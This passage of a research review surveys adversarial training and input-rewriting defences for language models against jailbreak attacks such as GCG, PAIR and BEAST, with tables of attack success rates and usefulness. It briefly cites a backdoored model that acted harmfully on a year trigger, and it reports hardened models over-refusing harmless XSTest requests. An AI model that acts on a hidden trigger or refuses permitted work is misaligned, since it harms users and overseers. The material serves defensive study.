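Dékány and colleagues also counted failures differently. They tried seven kinds of attack, including the plain request, on each of 40 harmful requests, and counted the defence as broken for that request if any of the seven worked. Their tests of usefulness included XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that over-cautious models tend to refuse.

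| Model | Any attack works: undefended | CAT | MixAT | XSTest requests answered: undefended | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 50.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 25.0% | 98.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 15.0% | 99.2% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

MixAT was far more robust than CAT on all four models. CAT looks much better when each attack is scored separately. On Llama-3-8B, CAT reduced the success rate of GCG from 47.5% to 7.5% and of human-written jailbreaks from 82.5% to 5%. But PAIR's success rate rose slightly, from 67.5% to 70%, so an attacker who could try every attack still succeeded on most requests.

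The loss of usefulness is severe, with three of the four MixAT models refusing more than half of the harmless XSTest requests. Their MMLU accuracy fell by at most about two points, which supports the warning about multiple-choice tests. Developers can ease the trade-off between robustness and usefulness after training by scaling down the LoRA correction that MixAT makes to the weights. On Zephyr, applying between half and all of this correction kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness.

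Chat models, like classifiers, were better defended when the training attacks were generated against the current model. When Dékány and colleagues generated all of them against the undefended model instead, the share of requests with a successful attack rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr (their main table gives 15%, not 12.5%, for the normal version) and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. Adding a few GCG attacks found by search to the normal training mix lowered the share on Llama-3-8B from 25% to 15%, but made training about eight times slower.

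All these numbers are uncertain because the tests were small. A rate of 15% means six requests out of 40, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 29%. Differences in how researchers run an attack may matter even more. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2's Zephyr model and 10% against their own. Dékány and colleagues got 7.5% for the same R2D2 model and 42.5% for the published CAT model, which reverses the ranking. They also found that when they drew ten answers to each prompt, the chance of at least one harmful answer rose with the model's randomness setting, even though the average rate barely changed.

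### An embedding matrix without extremes

The error limit that Fu and Wang proved in April 2026 for a simplified transformer depends on the embedding matrix as well as on the size of the training perturbations. If an attacker can move $M$ of the $N$ demonstrations by a distance of up to $\rho$, the error is, apart from constant factors, at most

$$\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\,\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}+\text{a constant}.$$

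The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the perturbations used in training. If there are two singular values, both equal to 1, and $\epsilon=0.5$, the fraction is $2/1.0625\approx1.9$. If they are 1.8 and 0.2 instead, it is about 164, although their average is the same. Raising $\epsilon$ to 1 reduces the two figures to 1.0 and 10.5. A matrix that stretches all directions about equally therefore gives a better guarantee.

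Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty for unequal singular values to CAT, named the result ER-CAT, and tested it on six chat models. The win rate is the share of answers that a judge model rated above those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
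| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT and ER-CAT both made every model harder to attack with GCG but less useful. The penalty in ER-CAT seems to help on Vicuna, which kept most of its original win rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, ER-CAT lowered the win rate more than CAT did and added only one point of protection against GCG.

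The penalty may not have caused any of these differences. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and only 0.1 in ER-CAT. A weaker adversarial loss could by itself explain why Vicuna and Mistral stayed more useful and became slightly easier to attack. Varying the penalty's weight between 0.2 and 1.0 made little difference, and the published comparison doesn't include ER-CAT without the penalty.

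### More weight on the hardest attacks

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues changed how the trainer combines the losses from different attacks. Ordinary adversarial training averages them, so a rare attack that works very well may have little influence. Their method, WARDEN, looks for the worst reweighting $Q$ of the training examples that stays close to the original distribution $P$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\epsilon}\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L_\theta]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big\}$$

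WARDEN adds a second adversary, which chooses how much each example counts, to the one that perturbs the examples' embeddings. $\epsilon$ limits the reweighting, and $\kappa$ is a small constant that stabilises training. The worst-case weighting $Q$ gives an example with loss $L_i$ a weight proportional to $e^{L_i/t}$, so a smaller $t$ puts more weight on the hardest examples. If three attacks have losses of 1, 1 and 3, the hardest gets 38% of the weight at $t=10$, close to an equal share, and 79% at $t=1$. WARDEN works best when it recomputes $t$ for every batch.

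The method helped most where many attacks still worked. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the average success rate of four attacks on a CAPO model from 44.1% to 20.6% and barely changed scores on ordinary questions. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered the rate for MixAT from 3.1% to 1.3%. In other cases, the model simply refused more often. The best variant for Zephyr with CAPO cut attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model answered only 47.5% of 40 simple harmless requests, down from 97.5%.

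These figures make every method in the comparison look better than it would on harder tests. The four attacks do not include PAIR or the other rewording attacks that broke CAT in Dékány and colleagues' tests. The harmless requests are also easier than those in XSTest. In those earlier tests, MixAT's Llama-3 model answered 85% of the easier requests but only 40% of XSTest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to hard examples does not guarantee robustness to attacks unlike those in training.

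### Cheaper latent attacks on classifiers

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) returns to classifiers, now built by adding a classification head to larger decoders such as Llama-3.1-8B. He and colleagues tried to reduce the computation that latent adversarial training needs, about two-thirds of which goes to the attack's eight gradient steps. They therefore search for the perturbation on a surrogate, a copy of the model without a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward layers, and then train the full model on that perturbation.

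This depends on adversarial examples transferring from the copy to the full model. On Pythia, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, removing a quarter of the neurons from the copy raised GCG's success rate against the finished classifier only from 26% to 33%, but removing half raised it to 89%. When the quarter was chosen at random, the rate was 95%, so He and colleagues keep the neurons whose activity affects the loss most.

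To save more resources, they freeze the original weights and train only a small low-rank correction to the vectors in one layer. Correcting only the last token was not enough, because attention carries the effect of an attack on earlier tokens to the last one. The GCG attack succeeded 61% of the time with one corrected token and 26% with 20.

The table gives GCG's success against the IMDB film-review classifiers.

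| Model | Undefended | Full latent training | Cheaper version | Computation saved per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 33% | 31% |

The savings are modest and reduce robustness considerably. Full latent training did much better, and clean accuracy stayed at 95% or more. The task may explain part of the contrast with chat models, since a film review has one right label and the classifier cannot gain robustness by refusing to answer.

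### Other attacks, other tasks and later training

Adversarial training after pre-training solves the problem of the missing target because developers can choose one, and the protection closely follows that choice. In Dékány and colleagues' tests on Zephyr, R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks, reduced GCG's success rate from 85% to 0%, but persuasive rewordings still worked 65% of the time. A model trained on those rewordings had the opposite weakness, as rewordings worked only 2.5% of the time but GCG worked 55% of the time. MixAT, whose training included only one family of rewordings, generalised to some extent. Two other rewording attacks never succeeded against its Zephyr model, but GCG, the attack least like its training data, remained the most successful at 12.5%.

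A hidden trigger is even harder to deal with because the developer does not know what to search for. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and others in which a model behaved harmfully whenever the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and adversarial training could even strengthen this behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that latent attacks can remove such backdoors even if the developer does not know the trigger, but the developer still needs some description of the unwanted behaviour.

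There is little reason to expect that training a chat model to refuse harmful requests more robustly will also make it more robust on unrelated tasks. The trainer perturbs the harmful requests, rewarding the model for declining them, but leaves ordinary requests unchanged. If a user then asks the model whether a film review is positive, replacing a word with a synonym could change its answer as easily as before.

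Later fine-tuning could also undo the protection. Full fine-tuning removed most of the robustness of one of Nern and colleagues' image encoders, and a company that adapts a hardened chat model to its own data might see something similar. Jain and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the weights could deliberately fine-tune the refusals away and would then need no jailbreak. Sheshadri and colleagues report some resistance in a related case, where they used latent attacks to remove particular knowledge from a model and found that reteaching the model that knowledge took substantially more examples. For refusal, a direct test would be to fine-tune MixAT's models on harmless customer-service dialogues and then repeat all seven attacks.

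## Who can use adversarial training, and at what cost

If fine-tuning makes a hardened chat model less robust, a company can run adversarial training again only if it has the model's weights. A company that rents the model through an interface therefore can't, however much data and money it has.

Most people can't use adversarial training because one of its five requirements is the ability to change the model's weights. Finding adversarial examples takes less access, since TextFooler needs only the model's confidence scores, but the examples don't help the model until someone trains on them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* that all the defences they surveyed that change the model require full access to it.

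The trainer also needs a defined task and correct labels or target answers for it. Virtual adversarial training works without labels, but it only makes predictions more stable. The trainer must also have a plausible guess at what attackers will do, because adversarial training mostly protects against the attacks used in training. Searching for attacks and training on them also requires enough compute.

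| User | What is missing | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pre-training a base model | A task with right answers, and therefore a clear set of attacks | A penalty on unstable predictions, or adversarial training after pre-training |
| Firm fine-tuning open weights on a small labelled set | Nothing entirely, but labels and compute may be scarce | Adversarial fine-tuning against the likeliest attacks |
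| Customer reaching a model only through an interface | Access to the weights | Screening or rewriting inputs, or training a small classifier of its own |
| Someone adapting a model by prompt alone | Any change to the weights | Instructions and examples in the prompt, or rewriting inputs |
| Provider of a general assistant | One task that covers every use, and a full list of attacks | Adversarial training for chosen behaviours, such as refusal, plus separate filters |

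The firm with open weights is in the best position, although it has to guess which attacks to expect. If it lacks the resources to search for attacks, it could try PURE, a module described in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025). PURE removes a principal component from each text's representation and needs only ordinary fine-tuning, with no adversarial examples. Its evaluation covered eight datasets but used general-purpose attacks, so an attack designed against PURE might succeed more often.

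The pre-training developer has the weights and the most compute, but no downstream task to train against. The developer can use ALUM's smoothness penalty instead, but it made each training step take about 2.2 times as long.

Providers often keep the weights private for security. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model*, describe access through an interface as a way for model owners to reduce risk. Restricting access this way makes gradient attacks harder, but it also stops customers from hardening the model for their own tasks, unless the provider lets them fine-tune it on uploaded examples. Those customers could upload attacked texts with their correct labels, but a search like TextFooler's would take hundreds of queries per review, and they would have to repeat it after each round of training.

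Someone who only writes prompts depends on the robustness the model already has. In Kumano's simplified setting, adding more clean examples to the prompt did not make an ordinarily pre-trained model more robust. Yang and colleagues describe prompts meant to prevent jailbreaks by reminding a chat model to answer responsibly, but there is little reason to expect these to stop an attacker from flipping a sentiment label by replacing a word with a synonym.

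### How the cost grows with model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of adversarial training for classifiers built from ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They gave each model a classification head and fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples per task.

Four of the tasks use ordinary text: detecting spam, classifying film reviews, judging which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, and judging which is more harmless. Two artificial tasks, given only to the Pythia models, are checking whether two passwords match and saying which of two words is longer. Howe and colleagues also attacked Qwen's chat models with harmful requests, but most of their results concern classifiers, because success is easier to define for classification and even small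 models do it well when they aren't attacked.

All three attacks add a short string of tokens, normally at the end of the text. The simplest attack tries random strings of ten tokens until one works. GCG also uses ten tokens but improves them with gradients. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the most damaging candidates, and needs no gradients. The added string should not change the right answer. For example, a work email about a failed download doesn't become spam when "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick" follows it. An attack's success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack changes.

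Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on the word-length task.

In each round of adversarial training, the program attacks 200 training texts and adds the results to a pool. It then trains the classifier on 1,000 texts drawn from this pool and the clean data, choosing recent and successful attacks more often. The number of GCG steps rises from 8 to 64 during training, because a fixed attack soon stops working.

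After five rounds, with 1,000 attacked texts in the pool, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas Dong and colleagues' film-review classifiers lost about 15 points. One likely reason is that an added string leaves the review unchanged, so a model can learn to ignore the string without becoming less sensitive to the reviewer's words.

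On the spam task, adversarial training with only 0.001% of the pre-training compute cut an attack's success rate against Pythia models from about half to less than 10%. Jain and colleagues had found that searching for text attacks on chat models took too much compute to repeat during training. The search is shorter for a classifier because the attacker only has to change one label, and a few dozen GCG steps are often enough.

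Larger classifiers needed fewer adversarial examples to reach the same robustness, but they used more compute in total. The compute for each training or attack step grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and the number of examples needed fell more slowly than model size grew. A model ten times as large would have to learn from a tenth as many examples to use the same total compute.

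Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the public data for the Pythia classifiers under a preregistered plan. He estimated that the compute needed to bring the attack's success rate below 10% grows as

$$N^{0.60},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much compute for adversarial training. The 95% interval for the exponent, 0.42 to 0.78, corresponds to between 2.6 and 6 times as much.

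For Pythia, pre-training compute grows in direct proportion to $N$, because all the models trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Adversarial training therefore takes up a smaller share of the developer's total compute as models grow. This doesn't help a firm that downloads open weights, because it did no pre-training and faces only the fourfold increase.

Larger models may have needed fewer examples partly because their examples were harder. Howe and colleagues gave larger models fewer rounds of training, to keep total compute similar, and spread the increase in attack strength across those rounds, so it rose faster for larger models. By the third round, the largest Pythia model was training on attacks of about 42 steps and the smallest on attacks of about 11. Canale notes that the training recipe varied with model size, so his exponent has the same weakness.

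### Attacks that were not in the training data

Training on GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, the weaker attack in these experiments. It worked against a longer GCG search too (128 steps instead of 64). Training on random strings was much less useful. It reduced GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped larger models less.

Howe and colleagues then moved the GCG string elsewhere in the text. When it appeared 90% of the way through, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness on the spam task, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it appeared at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, although they ran this compute-intensive test only once per model.

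The models may therefore have learned partly to ignore odd text near the end of the input, which would not help against an attack elsewhere. None of the attacks replaced words in the original text as TextFooler does, so training on added strings may not protect a firm's review classifier from synonym attacks, even if the model is large.

### The offence-defence slope

A defender can spend more on adversarial training, and an attacker can spend more on searching. To compare the two, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. For a model of fixed size, the relationship is approximately

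$$A=c\,D^{s}.$$

$D$ is the compute spent on adversarial training, $A$ is the compute the attacker needs per input, and $c$ is a constant for that model. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relationship between $D$ and $A$ is a straight line with slope $s$, the offence-defence slope. If $s=1$, doubling the defence compute doubles the attack compute needed for the same success rate.

At a slope of 0.5, quadrupling the defender's compute only doubles the compute an attacker needs, because $4^{0.5}=2$. To make the attacker need ten times as much compute, the defender would need 100 times as much. The slope was below 1 for every model size studied, so if both sides doubled their compute, the attacker's success rate would rise.

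An attacker can use more compute in total than the defender even when the slope is below 1. $D$ is the compute for all of adversarial training, which the defender does once, while $A$ is the compute for a single input. At a 2% success rate, an attacker would need about 50 inputs on average to get one success, so someone who wants to get thousands of spam emails past a filter could easily exceed the defender's total.

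Howe and colleagues think defence may still gain the advantage in the long run because the defender can also use a larger model. In their results, larger models shifted the whole line so that an attack required more compute for a given amount of defence, which means a larger $c$ in the formula. For example, if the slope is 0.5 and the defender uses 400 units of compute, an attack needs 200 units when $c=10$, half as much as the defence. A larger model with $c=40$ would raise this to 800, twice as much.

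But the slope is still 0.5, so the defender would eventually lose this advantage if they kept training the same model. With $c=40$, attack and defence compute are equal at 1,600 units, and beyond that the attack again needs less compute than the defence. The defender would stay ahead only if models kept growing and $c$ kept rising with them.

The evidence for such a trend is limited. The adversarially trained models had at most about 12 billion parameters, and differences between sizes were less clear for Qwen2.5 than for Pythia. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. Training methods that need less compute could improve the slopes, and Howe and colleagues suggest attacks on a model's inner layers as one possibility.

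An attacker could also switch to a method that model size does little to stop. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk Under Pressure* that going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in Qwen2.5 chat models multiplied the compute needed for a 50% success rate by 20 for GCG, but by only 2.8 for ready-made jailbreak templates.

### Rewriting the input

A customer who cannot retrain the model can still control the text that reaches it, for example by rejecting text that looks unnatural. This can be difficult even when an attacker adds nonsense. Howe and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a text. Strings added by the BEAST attack raised the average perplexity of only 9 out of 21 texts, and ordinary texts varied so much that no threshold would have separated them well from the attacked ones.

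The other option is to rewrite every text before it goes to the classifier. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained a model called ATINTER to undo adversarial changes. They started from T5, a pre-trained model that turns one text into another. To make the training data, they used TextFooler to attack a BERT classifier on film-review sentences from SST-2 and saved the text after each word TextFooler changed. They trained ATINTER to restore the original from any of these versions, and to leave unaltered sentences unchanged.

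They trained the rewriter, ATINTER, using only the first classifier, then put it in front of other classifiers without retraining anything. The table shows accuracy under a TextFooler attack.

| Classifier | Task | Without ATINTER | With ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 4.8% | 24.0% |
| RoBERTa | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 5.0% | 25.1% |
| DistilBERT | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 2.9% | 17.8% |
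| ALBERT | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 4.2% | 19.0% |
| BERT | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 10.7% | 29.3% |
| BERT | News topics (AG News) | 18.2% | 30.8% |
| BERT | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 1.1% | 2.8% |

ATINTER raised accuracy by an average of 16.6 percentage points on the three SST-2 classifiers not used in its training. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points in any row of the table. A customer could therefore train a rewriter on attacks against a public classifier and use it with a closed model, without sending the closed model hundreds of queries per text. However, the evidence comes only from BERT-type classifiers, and a large closed model may have different weaknesses.

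The protected classifiers still failed on about three-quarters or more of the SST-2 sentences under attack. The rewriter trained on film reviews also transferred unevenly to other tasks. It reached 30.8% on AG News, compared with 73.0% for a rewriter trained for that task, and it hardly helped on sentence pairs. The customer would probably still need examples from its own task to get good results.

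Gupta and colleagues also compared ATINTER with adversarial training, but their baseline was weak. With adversarial training, BERT reached only 5.7% accuracy on SST-2 under the TextFooler attack. Dong and colleagues' adversarial fine-tuning made BERT far more robust on longer reviews, although they used other attacks. The comparison is therefore a poor reason for a firm that has the model's weights to give up adversarial fine-tuning.

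Unlike a classifier, a rewriter can learn from plain text without task labels, because the original text is the right answer. Gupta and colleagues replaced 15% of the words in 100,000 Wikipedia sentences with similar ones and trained the rewriter to restore the originals. Adding this step before the usual training raised accuracy under attack by more than 2.5 points. The replacements were random, so this was not adversarial pre-training.

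Larger rewriters worked better. On SST-2, average accuracy under five attacks rose from 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter to 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one. But the larger one is more than 25 times the size of the smaller BERT classifier it protects. Even with the 220-million-parameter version, each prediction took 95 milliseconds, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains the classifier. Gupta and colleagues tested ATINTER only on classification. They acknowledge that an attacker could target the rewriter itself, but they did not explore this.

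### Later rewriters

A general language model can now do the rewriting with just a prompt. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) uses GPT-4o to paraphrase texts, summarise them, or translate them into another language and back before they reach BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. The attacks tested include TextFooler and three others that change words or characters. The paper reports that GPT-2, a much smaller model, can learn to rewrite texts about as well, which would reduce the cost of each prediction.

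GPT-4o rewrote samples that the attacks had already altered. Defending against those samples is easier than defending against an attacker who can query the rewriter and classifier together and keep searching for a change that still works after rewriting. Summaries and paraphrases could also remove the detail that determines the right answer, especially in tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

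Another group of methods randomly hides or corrupts parts of the input and then fills them in again to try to remove the attacker's changes. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, lists Text Adversarial Purification, DiffuseDef and MaskPure as three such defences for text classifiers. It found no published adaptive, diffusion-based attack that had broken any of them. This is not strong evidence of robustness, because it also found no comparable attack designed against DiffuseDef or MaskPure. For images, researchers have built attacks that follow gradients through the purification process. An attacker who can only query a customer's system could not do that directly, but could still search for word changes that often survive the random refilling.
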